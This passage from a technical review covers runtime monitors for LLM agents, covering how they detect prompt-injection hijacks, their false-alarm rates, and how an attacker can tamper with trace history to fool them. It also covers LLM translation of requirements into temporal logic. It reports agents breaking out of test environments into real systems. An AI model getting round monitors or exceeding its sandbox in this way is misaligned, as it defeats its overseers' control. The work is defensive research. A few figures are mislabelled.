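None of the three benchmarks has timestamps, so rules with time limits can't run on them. Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This confirms that the logic works, but not that it would catch real attacks.

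Labelling tools by name also caused errors. The words that marked an approval originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". Every call to `invite_user_to_slack` therefore counted as an approval and stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. Correcting this and similar mistakes raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrected word lists exactly matched the researchers' hand labels for 47 of 54 tool names. Other reasonable ways of labelling the tools gave detection rates between 69% and 80% and false-alarm rates between 26% and 44%.

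### One real alarm in 420

Most runs of a deployed agent contain no attack, so a false-alarm rate of 29.3% can make nearly all of a monitor's alarms false. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a successful attack. In 100,000 runs, the monitor would flag 70 of the 100 attacks and about 29,240 of the 99,900 other runs. Only about one alarm in 420 would be real.

In general, if π is the share of runs that are successful attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

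πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The estimate of f comes from only 123 benign runs. Its 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%, which implies that between one in 315 and one in 540 alarms is real.

The benchmark gives the opposite impression because its GPT-4o recordings contain almost 16 successful attacks for every benign run. Leaving aside failed attacks, 1,354 of the 1,390 alarms in those recordings, or 97%, were real. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and the share was fixed within each evaluation. One detector they trained scored a randomly chosen hijacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% it would still raise about 12 false alerts for every true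 one.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) makes the same calculation for classifiers that check text for injected instructions. For one classifier, 89% of alarms are real when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7% are real when one in 1,000 is.

Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules to select runs for human review rather than to block actions. Even this use looks doubtful at this attack rate, because with 1,000 runs a day, staff would review about 290 alarms daily and find one real attack roughly every day and a half.

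For half of its alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about 0.07% of benign runs. To show that a monitor stays under that limit, a company would need about 4,300 benign runs without an alarm. ContrAgent comes closer, and the AgentDojo figures that Xiao and colleagues report imply that about one in 12 of its alarms would be real if one run in 1,000 were an attack and its low false-alarm rate carried over to real use.

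### Checking where the payee came from

A rule that uses more of the trace can do better than one that reacts to every payment. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The final calls look alike, but a rule about the payee's history can separate them:

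G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

A payee counts as known if the account number appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in account data.

| Rule for payments, GPT-4o banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Any payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

(The benign figure of 79.2% given earlier for banking counts alarms from all five rules, while these rows count one rule each.)

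The payee rule avoids five false alarms in 25 benign runs but misses about 53 more of the 576 successful attacks. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, the rule would raise the share of alarms that are real from about one in 560 to one in 340, a modest gain for a company overwhelmed by alarms. Some false alarms seem unavoidable with this rule because customers do pay new suppliers.

The gain may also be smaller for other models. Across the 22 models, the payee rule lowered false alarms by a median of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs and report that the payee rule changed 75 verdicts, each time removing a false alarm. It could not have added any, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags. A similar rule for emails, which flags recipients missing from the user's contacts, lowered false alarms from 15.2%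 to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

A monitor cannot trust any history that an attacker can write to. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the definition of a known payee, so that an account number counts only if it came as the answer to a lookup that the agent had issued:

known_payee(p) ↔ O (lookup ∧ X result(p))

In words, the agent made a lookup at some earlier point, and the next event was that lookup's result, containing p. Information that only looks like account data no longer counts, because it isn't the result of a lookup. The repaired rule withstood all the tampering tried in tests. On the original traces, it flagged as many attacks and as many benign runs as before, so an evaluation without an attacker would have shown no difference between the sound rule and the unsound one. The repair still relies on the service that answers the lookup, so it offers no protection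 if an attacker controls that service.

Approvals need the same care. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that ignores any claim of approval in a tool's output. It accepts a customer's confirmation only from a trusted screen, and each confirmation covers one exact proposal and can be used only once. At the refund desk, an approval given on Monday would not cover later refunds.

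The log itself also needs protection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering.

### What a trace should contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that a benchmark should record for every event. Software that runs an agent already has this information when the agent calls a tool, so they expect recording it to add little overhead.

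| Fields | What a monitor could check with them |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Whether an approval has expired or a deadline has passed |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Who did what |
| `object`, `recipient` | Whether the approval was for this order or this payee |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Whether a value came from a system the company trusts |
| `approval_id`, `session_id` | Which approval an action relies on, and whether a contact existed before this session |
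| `state_before`, `state_after` | Whether the action was allowed in the current state, and what it changed |

Current benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and some runs also identify the object or the recipient. For example, the recipient can be recovered in 39% of AgentDojo runs and 58% of STAC chains. Kekatos and colleagues also want each approval to apply to an exact payee and amount, but the list has no separate field for an amount, so a payment system would need to add one.

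AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, and extra fields would not have added any. Each run has only one user message, which states the task, so the user cannot approve anything the agent later proposes. To find out whether approvals are always this rare, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded customer-service runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the customer's consent before any change.

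| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the relevant action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

None of τ-bench's tools records a customer's approval, so approvals appear only as sentences in the conversation. About 89% of the runs include a change that needs consent, and in roughly two out of five of those runs, a search of the conversation found no permission before the change. Either the agent went ahead without asking, or the customer agreed in words that the search didn't match.

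An approval rule's false-alarm rate could be much lower than the 29.3% on AgentDojo at a refund desk where a supervisor approves legitimate refunds, because the rule would let those refunds through. Nobody can yet measure that rate and the detection rate together, because τ-bench has no labelled attacks and AgentDojo has no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues think a benchmark with both would be the most valuable addition to the field.

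### Why monitors miss attacks

*The harm lies in what a message means.* About 29% of the STAC cases are harmful only because of their text. The general rules still flagged roughly 69% of these, since sending a message counts as an export. They flagged roughly 73% of the other cases, and the similar rates again suggest that the rules were triggered by the type of action rather than the harm. Most AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call to block. To catch this kind of harm, a monitor would need a model to label the text.

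Kekatos and colleagues also say the detection rate on R-Judge was low, at 23.6%, because recognizing the unsafe records requires understanding their meaning, and they argue that any rule-based checker would do as badly. Xiao and colleagues' results contradict this. ContrAgent flagged 87.0% of R-Judge's unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks, an advantage they wouldn't have on unfamiliar cases. Even so, much of the gap between the two detection rates must come from the choice of rules.

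Monitors miss attacks that use actions no rule covers. Kekatos and colleagues say that the 136 STAC chains their monitor missed end in actions outside the five classes, such as changing a spam filter or editing a calendar. At least one of them, however, ended in an action inside those classes, the deletion after `confirm_for_deletion`. Adding calendar rules would catch more attacks, but would presumably also flag many ordinary appointments.

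Monitors can miss unsafe runs because rules are missing, even when the labels are almost perfect. ContrAgent missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs recorded on SOPBench. When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential label, the share it caught rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute nearly all the remaining misses to requirements that no contract covered.

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, argues that n fixed rules can catch at most the share of attacks that follow the n most common patterns, so monitors do worse when attacks are more varied. The proof assumes that each rule catches exactly one pattern, but a broad rule, such as the one about unknown payees, can catch several. The supporting data cover only eight models.

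*The action never reaches a control boundary.* The monitor then receives no event to check, so better formulas don't help. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and an Anthropic disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 described tests in which agents got into the systems of real organisations outside the test environment.

A company can reduce the number of unmonitored routes by blocking every tool whose effects it can't describe. Sankar and colleagues did this when they tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in several kinds of application. About 13% of the calls that LeanGuard stopped used tools with unpredictable effects, such as general shell commands. The agents also had no permission to change data. Attacks in which the user directly requested something harmful succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the share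 of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The completion rate didn't fall in the telecom tasks, where legitimate work required no changes to data. LeanGuard enforced its policy correctly throughout, so the tasks were lost because the policy was very strict.

### After an action is blocked

A replay can show that a monitor would have blocked a call, but the rest of the recording continues as if the call had gone through. A live agent might instead ask for approval, give up, repeat the call or try another tool. Replay can therefore overstate how much a false alarm disrupts the task, if the agent would have obtained approval and finished it. It can also overstate how well the monitor protects against attacks, if a hijacked agent would have found another way to do the same harm.

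The few live tests suggest that agents often recover badly after a monitor blocks a call. In the healthcare tasks of SOPBench, ContrAgent told the agent why it had blocked a call and allowed it to try again. In the failed tasks the agent did not try again, and the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83%. *MENTOR* (2026) reports that the most common failure with other monitors was stalling, in which the agent keeps repeating a blocked call. DynaGuard, which uses a model as judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one case. Its judge received only the history of completed calls, so it had no record that its explanation had already failed and gave the same one each time. MENTOR instead suggests a specific call that the rules would allow.

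Sankar and colleagues tested two versions of LeanGuard on τ²-bench, using five Qwen models. When it refused a call, one version reported only that the call had not run. The other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Agents recovered from 34 refusals with the first version and 48 with the second. Both numbers are small compared with the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped across the two versions, though that total includes repeats and malformed calls.

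Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints. Hints helped the four smaller models, but the largest completed fewer tasks with them (71.2%) than without (75.9%). Each model attempted each task only once per version, so chance may explain some of these differences.

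## Can language models turn written requirements into formal specifications?

Someone has to write the rules for every monitor described so far, and the work is slow and easy to get wrong. A research scientist spent three days encoding 31 railway regulations for RvLLM, and Soteria's developers found mistakes in their own rules only when they audited their results. A language model can draft a formula in seconds. Many requirements have several correct translations, but researchers usually score these drafts against a single reference formula, as if there were only one.

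### One requirement, two formulas

Consider the rule "after an alarm the robot must stop until an operator clears it", with the propositions `alarm`, `stopped` and `cleared`. One translation is

G (alarm → (stopped W cleared))

which requires the robot to be stationary at the step when the alarm sounds. Another is

G (alarm → X (stopped W cleared))

which applies from the next step, so the robot has one step to brake. An engineer could defend either. The first suits a log with one entry per second, because a robot that reacts promptly has stopped by the time the software writes the entry. The second suits a log that records each change as a separate event, because the alarm then always comes before the stop.

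The two formulas disagree about the following trace, which we can call the rolling stop.

| Step | What happens | Labels | Verdict, first formula | Verdict, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot drives | {} | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | Alarm sounds while the robot is moving | {alarm} | Violated | Undecided |
| 3 | Robot comes to a halt | {stopped} | Violated | Undecided |
| 4 | Operator clears it | {stopped, cleared} | Violated | Undecided |
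| 5 | Robot drives on | {} | Violated | Undecided |

"Undecided" is the best verdict that either formula allows, since a later alarm could always lead to a violation.

The word "it" causes a second problem. Suppose two alarms sound, the operator clears one, and the robot drives off. If "it" means the robot, a single clearance is enough. If "it" means the alarm, the second alarm is still active and the robot has broken the rule. Expressing that reading takes a formula with data:

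G ∀a (alarm(a) → X (stopped W cleared(a)))

When a model returns one of these formulas, it makes a choice that the person who wrote the sentence may not have considered.

### The steps from a sentence to a monitor

Most translation systems divide the work into some or all of these steps:

1. *Replace the domain phrases with placeholders.* The alarm rule becomes "after prop_1, prop_2 until prop_3". Researchers call this lifting. It makes sentences about robots, refunds and traffic lights look alike, so a translator needs fewer examples to learn from.
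2. *Translate the logical shape.* The shortened sentence becomes, for instance, G (prop_1 → X (prop_2 W prop_3)).
3. *Bind each placeholder to something the monitor can observe.* The robot's software might offer both `stop_command_sent` and `wheels_stationary`. If prop_2 is bound to the first, a robot that receives the command and keeps sliding satisfies the rule.
4. *Compile the monitor.* An established tool turns the finished formula into an automaton, as described for the refund rule.

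An error in the second step changes the formula's structure, which a trained reader can inspect. A binding error is harder to notice because the formula looks right, and finding it requires knowing what each name refers to in the robot's software.

### Four ways to get a formula from a model

The simplest method is free prompting, in which a developer gives the model the sentence, a list of propositions and perhaps some examples, and asks for a formula. Safety Chip used GPT-4 in roughly this way, with an expert checking the results. The method does not guarantee that the output is a valid formula or uses only the listed propositions.

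*nl2spec* (2023) breaks the translation into pieces that a person can check. The model pairs fragments of the sentence with fragments of the formula, and the user can correct any pair before the tool assembles the full formula. For the alarm rule, a user might see "until an operator clears it" beside "W cleared" and "after an alarm" beside "alarm → X", and decide whether the X belongs. The method assumes that someone has already linked phrases such as "an alarm" to propositions.

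Another approach restricts what the model can write. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes GraFT, a system that handles lifting and translation separately. For lifting, a small model labels each word with the number of the placeholder it belongs to, or with zero if it belongs to none. When GPT-4o did the lifting, it rewrote the whole sentence, and in one example it dropped "eventually", which would have changed the formula.

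For translation, GraFT uses the grammar of temporal logic to work out which tokens could come next. Let z_v be the model's score for token v, and V_t the set of tokens that the grammar allows at step t. The probability of v is then

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), with the sum over all u in V_t

if v is in V_t, and zero otherwise. At each step the model chooses among at most 20 tokens instead of 32,182, so its output is always a well-formed formula. The grammar can't help with meaning, though, since both translations of the alarm rule are well formed.

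After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT correctly translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of sentences into formulas on three older datasets of robot instructions. But those datasets contain only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas, so most of the test formulas had probably appeared in the training data. When English and colleagues left one dataset out of the training, accuracy on that dataset fell to between 21% and 63%.

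The remaining method is filling in templates. The model picks a pattern, such as "response" or "precedence", from a list and fills its slots with propositions. This also guarantees a well-formed formula, and an expert can check every pattern in advance. But no model can use this method to correctly translate a requirement that fits none of the patterns.

### VLTL-Bench: accurate translation, weak binding

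In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier scores were misleading because most tests covered only the logical shape. Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, also tests the other steps. Its three settings are a warehouse robot, a search-and-rescue robot and a traffic-light controller. Each comes with a formal list of its actions and objects.

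The benchmark's sentences come from 43 templates, 36 of them based on nl2spec's dataset. Software fills each template with actions and objects, varies the wording, and produces the correct formula and bindings, one trace that satisfies the formula, and one that violates it. GPT-4o then helps remove sentences that make no sense.

A typical instruction to the robot in the warehouse setting is "drop off the long chair to the loading dock", and the correct proposition is `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`. The search-and-rescue setting includes an action called `avoid`, which a translator can easily mistake for the logical pattern "never".

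The table gives the best result for each step except translation, which has one row for a prompted model and one for a model trained for the task.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the domain phrases (average overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating the shape, GPT-4.1-mini with nl2spec's method | 89.1% | 91.6% | 88.4% |
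| Translating the shape, small trained model (NL2TL) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binding a single phrase | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Binding every phrase in a sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |

The small number of templates probably contributed to NL2TL's perfect scores. NL2LTL, a package that uses a fixed list of patterns, translated only 37% to 42% of the sentences correctly with GPT-4.1-mini, perhaps because many of the 43 shapes weren't on its list.

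The experiment may exaggerate the contrast between translation and binding. One of the two prompts for binding gave the model nine worked examples but no list of the setting's objects, so the model had to guess that the system's name for a long chair was `bench`. The other prompt supplied the full list but only three examples. With GPT-4.1-mini, the second prompt raised accuracy on single warehouse phrases from 23.8% to 34.4%, but lowered it on traffic-light phrases from 67.4% to 27.9%. Since the list and the number of examples changed together, we can't tell which mattered. Some of the wording is also odd. A person might hesitate over "long chair" too, because the warehouse's objects include a chair and a couch as well as a bench.

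English and colleagues also combined the best available parts and reported end-to-end accuracies of 54.4%, 60.1% and 46.2% for NL2TL. All but one of these figures match the results of a separate test, in which a formula passed if it classified both of its sample traces correctly. The end-to-end figures therefore seem to measure agreement on two traces, which is easier than getting the formula right. In the warehouse, no prompt bound every phrase correctly in more than 13% of sentences, yet 46.2% of the formulas passed. For example, a formula that requires one of three actions at every step can have the third action wrong and still pass if neither trace's result depends on that action.

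All of these scores come from small, outdated models, and the results changed quickly from one model to the next. On GLTL, one of the older datasets, nl2spec's method scored 44.4% with GPT-3.5-turbo, 77.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 89.8% with GPT-4.1-mini. The figures are best treated as historical. Whatever the scores, a benchmark that leaves out binding can't show whether a system is ready to produce monitors.

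### Translating on the robot itself

Binding is much easier when people use the system's own names. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested instructions such as "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". The correct formula is

F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

A simple hand-written rule that turns "street 5" into `street_5` found every necessary proposition in 98.2% of cases.

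Schön and colleagues mainly wanted speed. A robot underground may have no network connection and little battery power, so it can't send each instruction to a large model in a data centre. Their translator therefore uses LAYA, an open model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions instead of generating text. For the instruction above, four questions are enough: whether the robot must visit a place, which one, whether it must avoid a place, and which one. Ordinary software then assembles the formula from the answers.

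There are two versions. The *one-pass* version answers a fixed catalogue of questions in a single run of the model, which amounts to filling in templates. The *level-by-level* version handles nested formulas by choosing one layer of symbols at a time. Take the instruction to stay out of parking lot 2, whenever the robot is at street 5, until it reaches house 4. The model first chooses G, then →, then `street_5` and U, then ¬ and `house_4`, and finally `parking_lot_2`. The result is

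G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

Schön and colleagues used three sets of instructions. *Open APs* contains 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and moves objects. *Unseen Patterns* contains 1,992 sentences whose formulas have shapes absent from the training data. *Mine Rover*, which they created, contains 599 commands for an underground vehicle. They used the tool Spot to check whether each output accepted exactly the same traces as the reference formula. The table compares LAYA with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most accurate of five small language models that they trained on the same tasks, running on a laptop.

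| | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA: accuracy | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| LAYA: time and energy | 0.055 s, 0.84 J | 0.27 s, 4.84 J | 0.062 s, 0.92 J |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: time and energy | 0.26 s, 5.56 J | 0.20 s, 4.15 J | 0.59 s, 12.77 J |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in the cloud: accuracy | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra in the cloud: accuracy | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |

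On a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer small enough to fit on a robot, the one-pass version took 0.87 seconds and 5.2 joules per instruction on Open APs, and 1.31 seconds and 9.1 joules on Mine Rover. It was 2.6 to 4.9 times faster than Qwen2.5-1.5B. The level-by-level version was somewhat slower than Qwen2.5-1.5B on the laptop, and the gap was larger on the Raspberry Pi. There it took 7.47 seconds and 54.8 joules per nested formula, about four times the time and energy Qwen2.5-1.5B used, though it remained more accurate.

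The Mine Rover score is the most favourable because the researchers designed the commands and the questions together, so that every command had a matching set of answers. They express the general limit as a simple product. Let E be the event that the translator is able to produce the intended formula at all. Then

P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct | E)

On Mine Rover, P(E) is 1 by design. On Open APs, the catalogue covers 674 of the 678 reference formulas (99.4%), so nearly all the errors there come from choosing wrong answers rather than from questions missing from the catalogue. Schön and colleagues had inspected those formulas before they wrote the catalogue, but accuracy was almost as high (79.1%) on the 452 instructions they hadn't used for design.

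The cloud results bear on VLTL-Bench's finding about binding because the models, given a list of all 36 Mine Rover propositions, translated over 96% of the commands correctly, which required binding nearly every phrase. Current large models can apparently bind phrases well when the list is short and complete. Nested formulas are still harder, at about 74% correct, although each model had only one run and GPT-6 Astra used a low reasoning setting. Some errors may also be defensible readings that differ from the reference, as with the alarm rule.

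An error rate of one in 20 is tolerable if someone reviews each formula, but this translator is meant to work without asking the user anything, and the commands it translates include placing explosive charges. RoboGuard has the same problem because its trusted model writes new formulas for each scene while the robot is operating.

Templates at least resolve ambiguity consistently. The pattern library has separate entries for immediate and delayed reactions, so its designers have already noticed the ambiguity in the rolling stop example. It translates "avoid this until that" with the ordinary until, whereas the older catalogue of patterns uses weak until. The ordinary until makes the instruction about parking lot 2 also require the robot to reach house 4. As with the refund rule, a monitor gives the same verdicts with either operator, but a planner using the ordinary until would send the robot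 on an extra trip.

### Letting the model write the monitor too

In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) also use the model for the last step of the pipeline, generating the monitor. They use one set of prompts to have the model translate English into a past-time LTL formula, and another to have it turn the formula into a working monitor. Some of the prompts tell the model to check its own output, and Cohen and Peled report that this improves the results significantly.

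The model in this loop therefore checks its own draft. It can probably catch a missing bracket or a variable that never changes, but it seems less likely to catch a misreading of the requirement, because it may read it the same way again.

Generating code also adds a new place for errors. For the version of the alarm rule that gives the robot one step to brake, a correct monitor can store a single bit, `pending`, and run two lines at every step:

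```
if pending and not stopped and not cleared: report_violation()
pending = alarm or (pending and not cleared)
```

If the model writes these lines in the opposite order, the monitor reports a violation at step 2 of the rolling stop. The monitor would then enforce a stricter requirement than the formula the engineer approved.

Havelund and Rosu's algorithm already compiles any past-time formula correctly, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step when the formula uses standard operators. Ferrando cites Cohen and Peled's work as a way to make runtime verification more accessible, but argues that monitors must still be built formally.

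Language models are more useful when no compiler exists. Cohen and Peled's *LLM-Based Scheme for Synthesis of Formal Verification Algorithms* aims to teach models to write the verification algorithms themselves. *The Power of Reframing Using LLMs in Synthesizing RV Monitors* (2025) lets users describe new temporal operators in English. The model rewrites each description in several ways and writes code for each version, and the tool searches for traces on which the versions disagree. The user then chooses the intended meaning with the help of these traces.

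### Rules for agents, tested by running them

Models can also write rules in the special-purpose languages used to restrict agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules and tested them on the same kinds of task as the hand-written rules. The generated rules identified 71% of the hazardous household cases, and 96% of the cases they flagged were hazardous. In the driving tests, the generated rules kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios, while the rules from FixDrive did so in all eight.

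Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the written policies of τ-bench's shop and had it produce the Agent-C specifications. Its specifications differed from the hand-written ones, mostly by adding conditions that the rules for other tools already covered. For instance, a rule about refunds might check again that the customer owns the order, although the agent couldn't have looked up the order without passing that check.

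Kamath and colleagues tested the generated specifications by using them to guard a small agent, Qwen3-8B, on the shop's ordinary tasks. Conformance was 100%, and the agent completed 42.1% of the tasks within the policy. Both figures matched those for the hand-written specifications. This is encouraging because, without a guardrail, the same agent followed the policy in only 23% of those tasks, so there were many violations to prevent.

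However, the test didn't include the adversarial tasks, so it might not have revealed whether the model had left out a rule that matters only when someone is trying to cheat, such as the ban on refunds to a different payment account.

### Logging code for a railway monitor

A monitor needs events as well as rules, and much existing software doesn't record the events a monitor needs. In *Architecting software monitors for control-flow anomaly detection through large language models*, Vitale, Flammini and colleagues (2026) leave the rules to people and use a language model to add the logging. Their example is the procedure that a train's computer follows at the start of a journey under the European train control standard. The computer verifies the driver's identity, registers with the control centre, reports the train's position, obtains traffic information and receives permission to move.

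Engineers first draw the permitted order of activities as a *Petri net*, a formal diagram that can include choices, loops and parallel steps. The model receives this diagram and the program's source code, then adds lines to the code that record each activity under its name in the diagram. This is the same binding problem as before, except that the model has to match pieces of code instead of English phrases.

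When the program runs, a conformance checker finds the path through the diagram that best matches the log. It then computes a score called fitness:

fitness = 1 − (mismatches in the best alignment) / (mismatches in the worst alignment)

Suppose the diagram consisted only of the five activities in order, and the log lacked the position report. The best alignment has one mismatch. The worst matches nothing, which gives four unmatched log entries and five unmatched activities, or nine mismatches. The fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. A temporal monitor would report "violated" here. This method instead passes the fitness score and the number of mismatches for each activity to an anomaly detector, which learns normal values from logs of test runs.

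Vitale and colleagues checked the model's work against the engineers' diagram by measuring how much of the diagram's control flow appeared in the logs. The best result was 83% according to their abstract and 85% according to their introduction. The anomaly detector reached an F1 score of about 96%.

The missing 15% or so is a more serious problem than it looks from the high F1 score. If the model omits the logging for the position report, every run appears to skip the report. A strict monitor would raise an alarm on every journey, and the engineers would soon find the fault. But the anomaly detector could learn that a missing report is normal, and then it couldn't detect a train that really didn't send one.

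## How can anyone tell whether a generated specification says what was meant?

A generated formula can compile into a working monitor and still enforce the wrong rule. Before an engineer relies on the formula, software can check whether it is well formed, whether any trace can satisfy it, and whether it rules out any trace. The engineer also needs to know whether it matches what the requirement's writer meant, which software cannot determine.

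### What software can check

Here are five candidate translations of "every refund needs an earlier approval".

| Candidate | Well formed? | Can a trace satisfy it? | Does it rule anything out? | Does it match the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (refund → O) | No | – | – | – |
| (¬refund U approval) ∧ G ¬approval | Yes | No | Everything | No |
| G (refund → O refund) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| G (approval → O refund) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
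| G (refund → O approval) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A parser rejects the first row because nothing follows the O. The formula below it requires an approval both to arrive and never to arrive, so its monitor would report a violation whatever the agent did. The monitor for G (refund → O refund) never reports a violation, because O ("once") includes the present step and so every refund satisfies the formula.

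*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) runs these checks with the tool Spot. To test whether a formula φ is *satisfiable*, Spot builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying φ and checks whether it accepts any. To test whether φ forbids anything, Spot does the same for ¬φ. If no trace satisfies ¬φ, φ forbids nothing.

The formula G (approval → O refund) passes every check but reverses the rule that a refund needs prior approval. It allows an unapproved refund and reports a violation when the supervisor approves first. A company whose supervisors approve refunds only after payment might want exactly this formula, so no test that examines only the formula can determine whether it matches the intention.

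### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, combine small language models with a satisfiability checker called BLACK. One of their examples contains the requirements "every request must be granted" and "requests will not be granted":

G (request → F granted)

G ¬granted

A trace can satisfy both formulas, though they look contradictory, if nobody ever makes a request. The first formula then holds *vacuously*. The example also requires that some request will be made, or F request. With that added, BLACK reports that no trace satisfies the whole set.

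Requirements documents probably rarely state that a rule's trigger will occur, so an engineer should add a formula like F request before running the check.

A binding error can also go unnoticed because the formula holds vacuously. Suppose an engineer binds `refund` to a tool called `issue_refund`, but the payment software calls it `pay_refund`. The proposition `refund` is then never true, so the monitor never fires. Checking the formula cannot reveal this, but the engineer could find it by running the monitor on old logs and counting how often `refund` was true.

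### Finding rules that conflict

Rules that are sensible separately can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the refund desk has these five:

1. The agent must open the customer's card file before paying a refund.
2. After opening the card file, the agent must send no messages.
3. A confirmation message must eventually follow every refund.
4. A supervisor must approve every refund beforehand.
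5. The agent pays at least one refund.

Rules 1, 2, 3 and 5 conflict because paying a refund requires opening the file, which then prevents the confirmation. They form a *minimal unsatisfiable core*: no trace satisfies all four, but removing any one makes the other three satisfiable. The engineer can see from the core that rule 4 is not involved in the conflict.

ContrAgent looks for such cores in its library of contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the software tests whether all the assumptions and guarantees can hold together. If they can't, it lists every minimal core and reports as conflicts only those whose assumptions are compatible. For example, a contract that applies when the payment service is working can't conflict with one that applies when it is down. The test doesn't require any trigger to occur, so it could miss a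 conflict like the one above if the library lacked rule 5, because an agent that does nothing satisfies the other four rules.

A core can also expose a translation error. When Andresel and colleagues reworded "requests will not be granted" as "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. BLACK then reported a conflict between G ¬request and F request, which suggests a mistranslation. With two other wordings, one version of LTLGuard translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removes the contradiction. The test used three requirements and five rewordings, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

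### How many errors the checks miss

NeuroNL2LTL shows how often formulas can pass these checks and still be wrong. Its model writes stylised English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", which ordinary software converts into LTL. A repair module tries to fix any output that fails a check. On requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and finance, 86.2% of outputs passed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula.

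| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Do the checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 8.7% | Yes |
| No trace can satisfy it | 12.3% | Yes |
| Rules nothing out | 7.4% | Yes |
| Passes the checks but differs from the reference | 71.6% | No |

The shares in the table imply that about 20% of all outputs failed a check, while the 86.2% pass rate implies about 14%. Either way, only about a third of the formulas that passed matched the reference.

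Quansah and Bonnah inspected 100 of the missed errors. In 41, the model had grouped the formula wrongly, for example writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 had the wrong temporal operator, most often weak until instead of until, which may make no difference to a monitor.

Training rewarded NeuroNL2LTL's model for formulas that passed the checks. These rewards don't depend on the requirement, so a model could receive them by outputting G p every time. Accuracy was only 18.2% without this training, so it still helped, presumably because the model had already learned from correct examples. Only 18.4% of repaired formulas matched the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

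The missed errors are often simple. For example, LTLGuard translated "no message is left undelivered" as G delivered, which requires a delivery at every step. Even so, its best version translated 78.6% of 70 requirements correctly, up from 68.5% for the same model alone. Retrieving similar examples for the prompt seems to have helped most.

Larger general-purpose models do better on short requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 plain-English requirements from software documents and had six models from 2025 translate each one five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand, accepting any that captured the meaning. The share correct on the first try ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. These rates are rough because there were only 15 requirements and the researchers chose them.

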